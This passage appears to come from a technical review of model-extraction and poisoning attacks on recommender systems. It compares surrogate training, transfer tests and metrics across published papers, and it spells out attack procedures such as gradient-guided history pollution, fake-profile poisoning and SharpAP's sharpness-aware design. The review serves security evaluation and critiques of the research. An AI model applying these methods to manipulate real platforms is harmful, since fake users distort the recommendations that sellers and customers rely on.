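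The repair loss improved agreement only slightly, although it seems well suited to the near-miss problem. Over the same nine combinations of dataset and model, it raised average Agr@10 from 0.570 to 0.581, and more than half of that gain came from BERT4Rec on Beauty. In a separate test with NARM on MovieLens-1M, the best setting raised agreement from 0.7491 to 0.7523. The best weights for the two terms were around 0.00001 and 0.000001, so the terms hardly influenced training.

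Anyone reimplementing the method should also check its equations. As printed, they apply no correction to a pair that is badly out of order and keep pushing apart pairs that are already in the right order. This is probably an error in the write-up, since the baseline results are close to those of Yue and colleagues.

In the more useful part of the paper, the attacker uses a small sample of real histories to train two small models that guide the queries, rather than to train the surrogate itself. One model predicts which recommended item a user would pick next. The other predicts when a user would ignore the list, in which case the attacker adds a random item. With 1% of the real data, average agreement rose from 0.570 to 0.630, and 10% raised it only to 0.640.

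The gain was largest for NARM on Beauty, where the full method raised agreement from 0.410 to 0.651. Beauty is also the dataset where autoregressive histories leave most of the catalogue unseen, so much of the gain may come from the random items, but the experiments don't separate their effect from that of the real data.

### Real interactions and other people's data

The repair loss and the position weights were designed for sequential recommenders. In *Model Stealing Attack against Recommender System*, Zhu, Fan and colleagues (2023) attack three models that learn an embedding for each user: BPR, NCF (a neural network in place of the inner product) and LMF (a probabilistic matrix factorization). A surrogate that learns an embedding for each user can imitate the victim only for users in the attacker's data.

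Zhu and colleagues split each dataset in half by user. The victim trained on one half, and the attacker had 10% of that half. The attacker might also have the victim's top-50 lists for users in the sample, or the other half of the dataset, which covers different people but the same items. The table shows agreement for each combination. Ta-feng is a Chinese grocery dataset. The version of Steam used here has 25,387 users and is smaller than the one described earlier.

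| Dataset | Victim | 10% sample only | With lists | With other users' data | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-1M | BPR | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| MovieLens-1M | NCF | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| MovieLens-1M | LMF | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Ta-feng | BPR | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Ta-feng | NCF | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| Ta-feng | LMF | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
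| Steam | BPR | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Steam | NCF | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| Steam | LMF | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.68 | 0.96 |

The victim's lists barely helped on MovieLens-1M, perhaps because users in that dataset have so many interactions that the sample already reveals most of their tastes. For two of the three Ta-feng victims, the lists helped more than the other users' data did.

To use the other half of the dataset, the attacker trains a separate model on it. Each item then has two embeddings, one from that model and one from the surrogate. The item's final embedding is a weighted sum of the two, with weights that a small neural network computes for each user. Zhu and colleagues also tried a simpler approach, starting the surrogate from the other model's embeddings. With this approach, agreement for BPR on MovieLens-1M was 0.49, slightly below the 0.50 achieved without the extra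 data, probably because later training overwrote the starting values.

The extra data in this experiment are very favourable to the attacker because they come from the same platform and are ten times as large as the sample from the victim's half. A rival shop would have different customers and a different catalogue. The extra data still improved agreement when only a small part of the items overlapped.

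The choice of loss mattered much less than the data. Zhu and colleagues tried four combinations of BPR and margin losses on MovieLens-1M with all three kinds of knowledge. Across these combinations, agreement varied by about 0.01 for the BPR and NCF models and by 0.06 for LMF. Adding the other users' data and the lists to the bare sample had raised agreement by 0.08 to 0.29. Someone with limited time to build a surrogate should therefore work on the queries and data first.

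### Doing the task and copying the victim

Yue and colleagues report that their surrogates kept about 94.5% of the victims' recall@10 on average. That average seems to include surrogates trained on random histories and on autoregressive ones, whose average agreement with the victims was only 0.452 and 0.574, respectively. The surrogates therefore look nearly identical to the victims when judged by recall, even though about half of the items in their top-ten lists are different on average.

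Part of the reason is that Yue and colleagues measured recall by ranking the user's next choice against 100 randomly drawn items. If a model ranks the right product 1,000th of the 54,542 products in Beauty, fewer than two of those 100 items will outrank it on average, so it almost always lands in the top ten. Even a product ranked 5,000th lands there more than half the time. A victim that ranks the right product fifth and a surrogate that ranks it 1,000th would look equally accurate, although their top-ten lists from the full catalogue might have nothing in common.

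Agreement was probably measured over the whole catalogue, although the description of the experiment could be read as applying the same shortcut to it. With only 101 candidates, two unrelated models would share about a tenth of their top ten by chance, yet one surrogate on Beauty scored 0.043. Using the whole catalogue would make agreement a much stricter test than the recall figure printed beside it. Zhu and colleagues explicitly rank all items.

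A surrogate can also match the victim's top-10 lists fairly well but have much lower recall. When Zhao and colleagues copied SASRec on Beauty with autoregressive histories, Agr@10 was 0.597, but the surrogate's recall was 0.197 against the victim's 0.441. Sampled recall depends on how a model ranks random products from the whole catalogue, and these histories covered little of it. The surrogate had apparently learned which items the victim often recommends, but not much about the rest.

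### More data per item, and more queries

The share of empty cells in a dataset is a poor guide to how hard its victims are to copy, although papers on extraction regularly conclude that sparse datasets are harder. In the autoregressive experiments by Yue and colleagues, average Agr@10 was 0.667 on MovieLens-1M, 0.697 on Steam and 0.358 on Beauty. Steam has far more empty cells than MovieLens-1M, yet its victims were slightly easier to copy. The number of interactions per item fits the results better, at about 290 for MovieLens-1M, 330 for Steam and 7 for Beauty. A victim trained on seven interactions per item has probably learned rather arbitrary preferences among similar items, and a surrogate can only copy these by seeing them in the lists.

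Even the number of interactions per item doesn't fully explain agreement. Zhao and colleagues got higher average agreement on Beauty (0.68) than on Games (0.63), although Games has nearly twice as many interactions per item.

The effect of the query budget depends on the surrogate. Wang and colleagues reran the autoregressive method with 1,000 histories instead of the original 5,000. Averaged over MovieLens-1M, Steam and Beauty, agreement for a NARM surrogate copying NARM was 0.555, about an eighth lower than the 0.631 in the original experiments. For SASRec copying SASRec, it was 0.376, about a third lower than the original 0.574. The comparison is rough because the two teams trained their own victims.

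Zhu and colleagues got less regular results when they applied the autoregressive method to sequential victims on MovieLens-1M, giving it 5 to 30 times as many queries as their own attack. Agreement with SASRec stayed near 0.06 up to 20 times as many queries, then jumped to 0.49 at 25 times. For STAMP, another sequential model, agreement fell from 0.30 to 0.10, then rose to 0.40 as the budget grew. More data shouldn't make a copy that much worse, so some of these training runs probably failed, and the results are weak evidence about how many queries the method needs.

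### Which architecture to choose

Yue and colleagues found that a surrogate with the same architecture as the victim isn't always the best choice. They tested NARM, SASRec and BERT4Rec as surrogates for victims of all three architectures. NARM had the highest average Agr@10, at 0.597, followed by SASRec at 0.548 and BERT4Rec at 0.471. But Zhao and colleagues found that agreement was best when the architectures matched, and concluded that platforms should keep their architectures secret.

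These findings could both be true, because one concerns the best surrogate across several victims and the other the best surrogate for a given victim. Zhang and Liu report both patterns. Surrogates of the same type as the victim worked best, and NARM was the best surrogate when the types differed.

The averages in the 2021 paper point to a real disagreement, however. NARM apparently copied SASRec and BERT4Rec better than surrogates of those models' own types did. It averaged about 0.58 after removing the matched cases, which the paper's main results report separately, while the same-type surrogates averaged about 0.55.

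Wang and colleagues provide a further test, with 1,000 queries. Each cell shows Agr@10 for the autoregressive method and then for Sim4Rec.

| Victim | Surrogate | MovieLens-1M | Steam | Beauty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NARM | NARM | 0.689, 0.710 | 0.611, 0.642 | 0.364, 0.398 |
| NARM | SASRec | 0.549, 0.585 | 0.512, 0.561 | 0.334, 0.369 |
| SASRec | SASRec | 0.502, 0.723 | 0.502, 0.645 | 0.125, 0.242 |
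| SASRec | NARM | 0.354, 0.644 | 0.187, 0.579 | 0.075, 0.192 |

Matching did better in all twelve comparisons, including those with the query method from the 2021 paper. So although SASRec needs more data, a small budget can't explain why NARM did so well there.

Differences in training are a more likely explanation. With autoregressive histories on Beauty and Steam, matched NARM surrogates averaged 0.57 and matched SASRec surrogates 0.53 in the 2021 paper. Zhao and colleagues used the same datasets and query method but got 0.53 for NARM and 0.68 for SASRec. So NARM's lead in the 2021 paper may come from how that team trained its models rather than from the architectures. The victims also differed, so settling this would require training all three surrogates on the same victims with more than one training set-up.

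Simple models have also worked well as surrogates for non-sequential recommenders. BPR was the best surrogate across the three victims that Zhu and colleagues tested on MovieLens-1M. *Data-Free Model Extraction for Black-box Recommender Systems via Graph Convolutions* found graph convolution, the neighbour-averaging used in LightGCN, more effective than other architectures. It also warns that a badly chosen surrogate can overfit the generated data.

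On balance, the evidence favours matching the victim's architecture when the attacker knows it. An attacker who doesn't know it can train several types on the same lists and compare them, which takes more computing time but no extra queries.

### Checks before relying on a surrogate

That comparison needs lists that weren't used in training. The tester should set aside whole histories, perhaps 500 of 5,000, rather than individual lists. The first 49 items of a history and the first 50 produce almost the same list, so splitting by list could put one in training and the other in the test. A tester who owns the victim can also measure agreement on real histories, which an attacker usually can't do. The gap between the two results shows how far an attacker would overestimate the surrogate.

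An agreement of 0.7 is hard to interpret without low and high reference points. If the victim recommends the same popular items to nearly everyone, a fixed list of those items could score almost as well. This might explain some of the very high figures that Zhu and colleagues report on Steam, where a surrogate for NCF reached 0.85 without seeing any of the victim's lists. For a high reference point, the tester can retrain the victim on its own data from a different random start and measure how well the two versions agree. If they share only 75% of their top ten, a surrogate at 0.7 matches the victim almost as well as the retrained version does.

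Agreement can also vary with list length. Zhang and Liu report that a SASRec surrogate on Beauty matched the victim's first item 68% of the time but only 37% of its top ten. Reporting Agr@1, Agr@10 and Agr@50 would show this variation, and training each surrogate several times would reveal unstable runs like those with STAMP.

Attacks change histories or training data, so a surrogate also has to respond to such changes as the victim does. For profile pollution, the tester can append the same item to a set of histories and compare which items enter each model's list. Suppose the victim's top ten gains X, Y and Z while the surrogate's gains X and W. The two lists may still share seven or eight items, but the surrogate predicted only one of the victim's three new items. A surrogate trained on random histories may have learned little beyond the effect of the last click, so a second test changes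 the early items in a history and keeps the last one.

The target item needs its own check because it usually starts outside the victim's list, where the attacker can't see its rank. If some of the collected lists contain it, the tester can see whether the surrogate recommends it for the same histories. If none do, the surrogate has learned only that the target ranks below the listed items, and high average agreement is almost no evidence of how the victim would rank it.

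## Measuring whether an attack on the surrogate works on the victim

A transfer test measures how an attack developed on the surrogate affects the victim. The test is easy to run, but the result needs careful interpretation. A hit ratio of 5% after an attack could mean that the attack transferred well, that any fake users would have had the same effect, or that the victim was already recommending the target item to 4% of users.

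### The runs a test needs

For poisoning, the tester fixes the target items, the number of fake users and the size of each fake profile, then keeps them the same throughout:

1. Train the victim on the real data alone and record how often it recommends the targets.
2. Design fake profiles on the surrogate, add them to the real data and train the victim again from scratch.
3. Do the same with simple fake profiles that combine the target with random or popular items.
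4. Run the same attack method on the victim itself and retrain the victim on those profiles.
5. Repeat all of this with other targets and other random starting points.

Each additional victim needs its own full set of runs. Profile pollution requires no retraining, so the tester appends items to real histories instead.

The third run measures the effect that any fake users would have had. The fourth shows whether a weak result comes from poor transfer or from a victim that is hard to move. Many papers leave out the fourth run. For example, the pollution baselines in Zhang and colleagues' 2026 framework include random items, items similar to the target and reinforcement learning, but not their own attack designed on the victim.

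The tester also has to finish designing the attack before trying it on the victim. Zhang and colleagues describe a last step in which the attacker checks the polluted history on the victim and refines it if necessary. An attacker with queries left could reasonably do this, but the result then reflects both transfer and feedback from the victim. Their attacker also uses historical logs, which a data-free attacker wouldn't have, to find items that often occur with the target.

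The number of targets affects the score too. Xie and colleagues promote five items at once and count a hit if at least one of them appears in a user's list. If each item independently appeared in 1% of lists, the hit ratio would be 4.9%, so their hit ratios aren't comparable with those for a single target.

They average ten runs that differ in the targets, the initial fake profiles and the training seed. For LightGCN with no attack, they report a hit ratio of 0.0417 with a spread of 0.007, which is about as large as the attack's effect. Much of this spread probably comes from the choice of targets, since some items are far more popular than others. Subtracting each run's own no-attack hit ratio before averaging would remove that part of the spread.

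### Three measures and their disagreements

Let b be the victim's hit ratio with no attack, s the hit ratio after the attack designed on the surrogate, and w the hit ratio after the same attack designed on the victim. Then

absolute gain = s − b,

relative gain = (s − b) / b,

share of the white-box gain = (s − b) / (w − b).

The table applies the first two to results from Xie and colleagues on MovieLens-1M. The attack is RevAdv, their name for the 2020 attack by Tang and colleagues. They designed it on WRMF, with 1% fake users, and measured HR@20. SGL and SimGCL are versions of LightGCN with an extra training objective.

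| Victim | No attack | After attack | Absolute gain | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRMF (the surrogate) | 0.0614 | 0.0743 | 0.0129 | 21% |
| BPR | 0.0294 | 0.0333 | 0.0039 | 13% |
| LightGCN | 0.0417 | 0.0491 | 0.0074 | 18% |
| SGL | 0.0171 | 0.0196 | 0.0025 | 15% |
| SimGCL | 0.0152 | 0.0203 | 0.0051 | 34% |

SimGCL has a smaller absolute gain than WRMF and LightGCN but a larger relative gain. Of 6,014 users, the attack won over about 78 on WRMF, 45 on LightGCN and 31 on SimGCL. An attacker paid by the view would therefore prefer WRMF, although SimGCL looks the most vulnerable in percentage terms.

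Xie and colleagues argue from relative gains that attacks transfer poorly. Their opening example uses top-ten lists, where the attack raised the hit ratio by 32% on WRMF and by only 16% to 22% on BPR, LightGCN and SGL. It leaves out SimGCL. NDCG on the top 20, which gives more credit for higher places, also tells against them: it rose by 32% on WRMF but by about 39% on both BPR and LightGCN. So the same attack on the same data transferred badly or well depending on the measure. (The NDCG values are tiny and rounded, so these percentages are rough.)

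SimGCL's 34% gain is also doubtful because its no-attack hit ratio differs between two experiments on the same dataset. Xie and colleagues report 0.0152 in the first and 0.0242 in the second, which used LightGCN as the surrogate, while the other four victims have the same baselines in both. In the second experiment, the attack raised SimGCL's hit ratio to 0.0290, almost the same absolute gain as in the first but a relative gain of only 20%. If 0.0242 were the right baseline for the first experiment, the attack would have lowered the hit ratio.

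The second experiment also includes the white-box run for LightGCN. RevAdv reached 0.0532 when designed on LightGCN itself, a gain of 0.0115. The attack designed on WRMF gained 0.0074 on LightGCN, or 64% as much. On WRMF, the attack designed on LightGCN gained 69% as much as the one designed on WRMF.

Dividing the hit ratios without first subtracting the baseline makes transfer look much better. By that method, the WRMF attack reaches 0.0491 / 0.0532 = 92% of white-box strength on LightGCN, but the baseline with no attack already reaches 78%.

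The share of the white-box gain becomes erratic when the white-box attack barely moves the victim, and any ratio is undefined when its denominator is zero. In one comparison on Amazon Books, Mao and colleagues report an HR@20 of 1.14% for IndirectAD and exactly zero for the closest earlier attack, so the improvement can't be expressed as a multiple. They also report the target's average rank in the whole catalogue, which can change even when no user sees the item. This helps diagnose a failed attack, although a move from 900th to 400th place is worth nothing to a seller.

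Publishing b, s and w lets readers calculate whichever measure they need.

### A 4,000-fold gain

In their 2018 paper on graph-based recommenders, Fang and colleagues report that adding 1% fake users raised the hit ratio (HR@10) for random targets 33-fold in a white-box test and about 4,000-fold in a black-box test on the same dataset. In both tests, the attacker designed the fake profiles using a random-walk recommender. The victim used that same recommender in the white-box test and matrix factorization in the black-box test.

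| Dataset | Victim | No attack | Random filler items | Designed attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Instant Video | Random walk (the surrogate) | 0.0019 | 0.0377 | 0.0625 |
| Amazon Instant Video | Matrix factorization | 0.0001 | 0.4142 | 0.4158 |
| MovieLens-100K | Random walk (the surrogate) | 0.0022 | 0.0030 | 0.0069 |
| MovieLens-100K | Matrix factorization | 0.0104 | 0.0125 | 0.0124 |

The multiple of 4,000 comes from dividing by a baseline of 0.0001. With 5,073 users, that baseline is half a user per target, or about five hits across the ten targets. It is also rounded, so the true value could be anywhere from 0.00005 to 0.00015, which puts the multiple between roughly 2,800 and 8,300.

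The absolute gain is still large, at more than 40% of users. Fang and colleagues explain that matrix factorization does poorly on sparse data, so it recommends a typical target to almost nobody until the fake users supply many ratings. This fits the Video data, where the average item has 4.5 ratings and the attack adds about 50 top ratings to the target. There also seems to be a threshold, because half as many fake users raised the hit ratio to only 0.034.

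But the design of the attack contributed almost nothing on the matrix-factorization victim, where fake users with random filler items achieved more than 99% of the designed attack's gain, compared with 59% on the random-walk recommender. With 3% or 5% fake users, the random profiles did slightly better than the designed ones. On MovieLens-100K, the designed attack had no advantage with 1% fake users and a modest one with 5% (0.0226 against 0.0198).

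So the experiment is good evidence that matrix factorization on sparse ratings is easy to poison, but poor evidence that an attack optimized on one recommender transfers to another. Fang and colleagues didn't design an attack on the matrix-factorization victim, so it's unclear how much better a well-informed attacker would have done.

### A stronger heuristic

A designed attack can beat random profiles by a wide margin even when most of its success comes from a simple rule. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Neighborhood-based Recommender Systems* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2019) presents UNAttack, an attack on a recommender that finds each user's 30 most similar users and adds up their ratings, weighted by similarity. UNAttack builds fake users one at a time. Its loss falls when the fake user becomes more similar to a real user than the current neighbours are, and when the target item scores higher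 than the items already on that user's list.

Chen and colleagues then added the same fake users to the training data of two other recommenders, BPR matrix factorization and the neural model NCF. The table shows HR@20 for random targets with 2% fake users. The co-visit rule fills each fake profile with items that users often rate together with the target.

| Dataset | Victim | No attack | Random filler | Co-visit rule | UNAttack |
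|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FilmTrust | Neighbourhood (the surrogate) | 0.0058 | 0.0107 | 0.0314 | 0.1274 |
| FilmTrust | BPR | 0.0012 | 0.0079 | 0.2164 | 0.2565 |
| FilmTrust | NCF | 0.0011 | 0.0312 | 0.0981 | 0.2223 |
| MovieLens-100K | Neighbourhood (the surrogate) | 0.0057 | 0.0057 | 0.0469 | 0.0911 |
| MovieLens-100K | BPR | 0.0052 | 0.0173 | 0.0189 | 0.0247 |
| MovieLens-100K | NCF | 0.0079 | 0.0154 | 0.0169 | 0.0247 |
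| Amazon Video | Neighbourhood (the surrogate) | 0.0036 | 0.0429 | 0.1035 | 0.1794 |
| Amazon Video | BPR | 0.0033 | 0.0132 | 0.3443 | 0.4082 |
| Amazon Video | NCF | 0.0055 | 0.0652 | 0.1657 | 0.3260 |

On FilmTrust and Amazon Video, the attack had a larger effect on the two unknown victims than on the surrogate it was designed for. On the denser MovieLens data, its effect on the unknown victims was only about a fifth of its effect on the surrogate.

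For BPR on FilmTrust, the co-visit rule achieved 84% of UNAttack's gain, compared with 21% on the surrogate, so most of UNAttack's advantage over the rule disappeared when the victim was BPR. Random filler items achieved less than 3%, which on its own would suggest that nearly all of the effect came from the optimization. UNAttack's advantage was larger against NCF, where the co-visit rule achieved 44% of its gain on FilmTrust and 50% on Amazon Video. A tester should therefore compare an attack with the best simple rule available as well as with random profiles.

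The random attack baseline for BPR on Amazon Video looks wrong in the table. Its hit ratio falls from 0.0874 with 1% fake users to 0.0132 with 2%, and two similar heuristics show the same drop. This could be a misprint, so the comparison with UNAttack is safer at 1%, where UNAttack's hit ratio is 0.3651.

UNAttack multiplied the Amazon hit ratio by 59 on NCF and by about 123 on BPR, and Chen and colleagues conclude from this that NCF is more robust. The absolute gains were closer, with NCF's at 79% of BPR's. Much of the difference in multiples comes from the baseline hit ratios, which were both close to zero (0.0055 for NCF and 0.0033 for BPR).

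### With a white-box run for comparison

*Unveiling Vulnerabilities of Contrastive Recommender Systems to Poisoning Attacks* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2024) includes an attack designed on the victim, which the last two experiments lacked. It studies recommenders that use contrastive learning, an extra training objective that spreads the embeddings of users and items apart. This gives unpopular items a better chance of reaching users, and the attacker's target is often unpopular. The paper's attack, CLeaR, uses fake profiles designed to increase this spreading and push the target up users' lists.

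The transfer test used the DouBan dataset, with surrogates and victims trained independently even when they shared an architecture. The table shows HR@50 with 1% fake users. SSL4Rec and XSimGCL are also contrastive models.

| Victim | Random filler | NGCF surrogate | LightGCN surrogate | Designed on the victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGCN | 0.0010 | 0.0019 | 0.0021 | 0.0023 |
| SSL4Rec | 0.0019 | 0.0166 | 0.0171 | 0.0181 |
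| SGL | 0.0038 | 0.0084 | 0.0089 | 0.0101 |
| SimGCL | 0.0058 | 0.0128 | 0.0132 | 0.0159 |
| XSimGCL | 0.0059 | 0.0077 | 0.0082 | 0.0100 |

The LightGCN surrogate reached 82% to 94% of the white-box result, and the NGCF surrogate reached 77% to 92%. These percentages do not account for the baseline, but that matters little here because the contrastive models recommended the targets to at most 0.02% of users before the attack. The comparison with random filler matters more, because random filler reached only 10% of the white-box result on SSL4Rec but 59% on XSimGCL. The surrogates' 77% and 82% on XSimGCL are therefore less impressive.

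This is a fairly easy test of transfer, because all five victims use LightGCN as their base and NGCF is the model that LightGCN simplified. Wang and colleagues conclude that a surrogate similar to the victim works better, and the LightGCN surrogate beat NGCF in all five cases. But in Xie and colleagues' experiments, LightGCN was a worse surrogate than WRMF for attacking SGL, which is built on LightGCN. The RevAdv attack gained 0.0011 with LightGCN as the surrogate and 0.0025 with WRMF. That difference is no larger than the variation between runs, so similarity may still help, but it evidently doesn't guarantee a better attack.

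When a LightGCN surrogate is used to attack a LightGCN victim, the attacker already has the right architecture, so comparing the result with a white-box attack shows the value of knowing the victim's parameters. The surrogate attack scored 0.0021 and the white-box attack 0.0023. Wang and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the separate training runs, which is plausible, but they report no spread for these averages, and a difference of 0.0002 may be noise.

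The white-box figure for SimGCL is also inconsistent. It is 0.0159 in this comparison but 0.0099 in a separate experiment on the attack's two objectives, also on DouBan. With the lower figure, both surrogates would have beaten the white-box attack.

### Attacks launched from extracted models

The surrogates so far learned from real interactions. Yue and colleagues launched attacks from surrogates that had learned only from the victim's ranked lists. Their pollution attack extends a user's history like this:

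1. Append the target to the history as a placeholder.
2. Compute the gradient of the surrogate's loss for predicting the target next, and move the placeholder's embedding in the direction that lowers the loss.
3. Find the ten real items whose embeddings are most similar to the moved one.
4. Try each item in the placeholder's position and keep the one that gives the target the highest score on the surrogate.
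5. Repeat until the history has all its extra items.

Step 3 is needed because the moved embedding rarely matches that of a real item. Step 4 then checks the candidates directly, since similarity to the ideal embedding is only a rough guide.

Yue and colleagues also ran the attack on the victim itself. For NARM, the attack from the extracted model reached 94.8% of the white-box attack's strength on MovieLens-1M, 66.2% on Steam and 55.6% on Beauty. These percentages appear to compare the scores after each attack without subtracting the score before it. With that score subtracted, the NDCG@10 results they report for popular and unpopular targets suggest that the attack achieved roughly 94%, 61% and 45% of the white-box gain.

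The attack lost far more of its strength on Steam than on MovieLens-1M, even though the NARM surrogate agreed with its victim almost as well on Steam (0.722 against 0.747). This may be because the attacker appended ten items on MovieLens-1M and only two on Steam, so a poor choice mattered more on Steam. Whatever the cause, a tester can't infer whether an attack will succeed from the surrogate's agreement with the victim.

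The attack using the extracted models still beat all the simpler heuristic attacks on every dataset. On Steam, it raised the target's NDCG@10 from 0.070 to 0.381, averaged over the three victims. SASRec was the easiest victim to attack on Steam and Beauty, where its average rose from 0.071 to 0.571, while NARM's rose from 0.068 to 0.286.

These scores overstate what users would see, because Yue and colleagues ranked the target against only 100 randomly drawn items, as they did when measuring recall. Random ordering would give an NDCG@10 of about 0.045. The attack can also include the target among the appended items, as long as it doesn't appear twice in a row. A service that never recommends items already in a user's history would then not recommend the target to the attacked user.

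For poisoning, Yue and colleagues built fake histories that alternate targets with other items. They used the surrogate to choose the other items least likely to lead to the target, so that the retrained victim would learn to recommend the target even after unrelated products. To save retraining time, they promoted 25 targets at once. On the Beauty dataset, the average NDCG@10 rose from 0.066 to 0.240.

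Fake profiles designed on the surrogate worked about as well as those designed on the victim. Yue and colleagues suggest that the attack algorithm was therefore what limited the results, and that a more faithful surrogate wouldn't have helped. That seems right, but the surrogate may still have missed useful information about the victim, because an attack that makes little use of a model will work equally well from a good copy and a bad one. Much of the effect could come from repeating the target in every fake history, which the attack with random items in the alternate positions also does. The surrogate did contribute something, since the designed profiles worked better than those with random items.

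### Popular and unpopular targets

The choice of target items can change relative measures of an attack's success even when the attack reaches about the same number of users. Chen and colleagues tested UNAttack on the neighbourhood recommender with three kinds of target. With 1% fake users on FilmTrust, the hit ratio rose from 0.0001 to 0.0827 for items with almost no ratings, from 0.0058 to 0.0881 for random items, and from 0.3997 to 0.4804 for items that the recommender already showed to many users. The final hit ratios are 827, 15 and 1.2 times their baselines, but the absolute gains are nearly equal, at 0.0826, 0.0823 and 0.0807.

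Pollution and poisoning also respond differently to popularity. The table shows NDCG@10 for the attacks by Yue and colleagues on Beauty.

| Victim | Target's popularity | No attack | Pollution | Poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NARM | Top 20% | 0.261 | 0.650 | 0.425 |
| NARM | Middle 60% | 0.023 | 0.106 | 0.217 |
| NARM | Bottom 20% | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.086 |
| SASRec | Top 20% | 0.246 | 0.825 | 0.477 |
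| SASRec | Middle 60% | 0.030 | 0.556 | 0.309 |
| SASRec | Bottom 20% | 0.009 | 0.557 | 0.235 |

Pollution did not promote NARM's least popular targets, while poisoning had some effect. This is probably because pollution relies on what the victim has already learned about the target, which is very little for a product with a handful of reviews. Poisoning adds interactions, so the retrained model learns more about the target. With SASRec, however, pollution promoted the least popular targets as well as the moderately popular ones.

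Across all datasets and victims, poisoning raised the score by 31% for the most popular targets, by over 300% for the middle group and by over 1,000% for the least popular. Yue and colleagues conclude that poisoning helps unpopular items more, but the absolute gains for these items are often smaller. On Steam, for example, the least popular targets rose from 0.000 to 0.004, while the most popular ones gained between 0.013 and 0.034.

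The popularity of the target items can change which victim looks most vulnerable. When Xie and colleagues attacked five models using WRMF as the surrogate, random targets produced the smallest absolute gain on SGL. When they drew all five targets from the most popular 20% of items, the gain was larger on SGL (0.0293) than on the surrogate (0.0236). The same was true for unpopular targets (0.0032 against 0.0023). Random draws mix the two groups in varying proportions, and about a third of draws of five items contain no popular item. Testing popular and unpopular targets separately takes twice as many training runs, but it prevents a few popular items from determining which victim appears safest.

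## Making an attack depend less on one surrogate

Fake profiles designed on a surrogate work partly through patterns that any recommender would learn from the data and partly through peculiarities of that one model. The search for fake profiles exploits both, because both lower the attack loss, but it overfits to the surrogate when it relies on the peculiarities, which are useless against a different victim. Suppose one set of fake profiles gets the target item into 10% of users' lists on the surrogate and 2% on another recommender, while a second set gets it into 8% and 6%. An attacker who checks only the surrogate picks the first set and reaches a third as many users on the other recommender as the second set would have.

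Chen and colleagues suggest that UNAttack worked on other victim models because nearly all collaborative filtering models learn correlations between users' histories, and different models may learn similar ones. Mao and colleagues attribute IndirectAD's transfer mainly to the link that its fake profiles create between the trigger and the target, which is in the data whatever model the platform trains.

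However, attack designers often take the surrogate as given. *Diversity-aware Dual-promotion Poisoning Attack on Sequential Recommendation* (2025), which introduced the DDSP attack, trains a surrogate on public histories. It treats better ways of obtaining a surrogate as a topic for research on model extraction.

### Designing against a shifted surrogate

In April 2026, Xie and colleagues proposed SharpAP, an addition to existing poisoning attacks that aims to reduce overfitting. It shifts the trained surrogate's parameters slightly in the direction that most weakens the attack, then improves the fake profiles against the shifted model. This adds a level to the two-level problem described earlier. In the same notation, with F for the fake profiles and A for the attack loss, the attacker solves

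choose F to minimize [the maximum of A(θ*(F) + δ) over all shifts δ of length at most ε].

The innermost level is still ordinary training, which produces the parameters θ*(F). The middle level finds the worst shift within the radius ε, and the outer level chooses the fake profiles.

Finding the exact worst shift would be slow, so SharpAP approximates it. Let g be the gradient of the attack loss with respect to the surrogate's parameters. For a small shift, the loss changes by about the inner product of g and δ, which is largest when δ points along g and uses the whole radius:

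δ = ε × g / |g|,

where |g| is the length of g. If g is (3, 4), its length is 5, and a radius of 0.05 gives a shift of (0.03, 0.04).

The formula printed in the paper appears to multiply by |g| instead of dividing by it. That would make the shift in the example (0.75, 1), which is 25 times as long as it is with division. This is probably a misprint, because the paper's later derivation works only with division, but anyone implementing the printed formula would end up with a different attack.

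SharpAP otherwise follows the usual cycle of retraining the surrogate and updating the fake profiles. In each round, it computes a new shift and uses the shifted parameters to get the gradient for updating the fake profiles. It then keeps only the highest-scoring items in each profile, up to the permitted number.

Suppose one set of fake profiles has an attack loss of 2.0 and a gradient of length 10, and another has a loss of 2.2 and a gradient of length 2. An ordinary attack selects the first because its loss is lower. With a radius of 0.05, the worst-case losses are about 2.0 + 0.05 × 10 = 2.5 and 2.2 + 0.05 × 2 = 2.3, so SharpAP selects the second. The first set is "sharp", meaning that its loss rises steeply when the model changes a little.

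The extra work is one more gradient computation per round, which is small compared with retraining. On MovieLens-1M, RevAdv's running time rose from 465 to 483 seconds.

### Results on five victims

Xie and colleagues added SharpAP to five attacks, including RevAdv, CLeaR and DDSP, with WRMF as the surrogate and 1% fake users. On MovieLens-1M, RevAdv's average HR@20 against LightGCN over ten runs rose from 0.0491 to 0.0642. The spreads were 0.003 and 0.002, so the increase is unlikely to be due to chance.

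The table converts the results for RevAdv into the number of real users won over, compared with no attack. Each cell shows the number without SharpAP, then with it. Gowalla is a dataset from a location-sharing service.

| Victim | MovieLens-1M (60 fake users) | Gowalla (131) | Amazon Books (526) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRMF (the surrogate) | 78 → 102 | 21 → 30 | 11 → 17 |
| BPR | 23 → 84 | 20 → 58 | 5 → 13 |
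| LightGCN | 45 → 135 | 87 → 150 | 7 → 16 |
| SGL | 15 → 35 | 84 → 126 | 6 → 16 |
| SimGCL | 31 → 49 | 45 → 68 | 27 → 38 |

On MovieLens-1M, the number of users won over rose by about 30% on the surrogate but roughly tripled on LightGCN and more than tripled on BPR. We would expect this if SharpAP reduced overfitting to the surrogate. The other four attacks also improved on every victim and dataset.

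The Amazon figures are much less alarming for a platform. The original attack was so weak on that dataset that, even after large relative improvements, the strongest of the five attacks uses more than 500 fake users to win over about 48 real ones.

Adding SharpAP to RevAdv increases HR@20 by 30% on BPR and 5% on WRMF compared with RevAdv alone. Xie and colleagues write that SharpAP "boosts" HR@20 by 48% and 27% respectively, but these figures compare the combined attack with no attack.

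Most of the benefit also goes to items that are already popular. For targets from the most popular 20% of items, SharpAP raised RevAdv's hit ratio on LightGCN from 0.1027 to 0.1326, or about 180 more users. For the other 80% of items, it rose from 0.0078 to 0.0088, or about six more users, so a seller trying to launch an obscure product would gain very little.

SharpAP also kept an advantage against three defences, one that removes suspected fake users and two that train the recommender to withstand poisoning. On LightGCN, the most effective defence, PamaCF, cut the HR@10 of RevAdv with SharpAP from 0.0259 to 0.0216, still above the 0.0186 that plain RevAdv reached with no defence.

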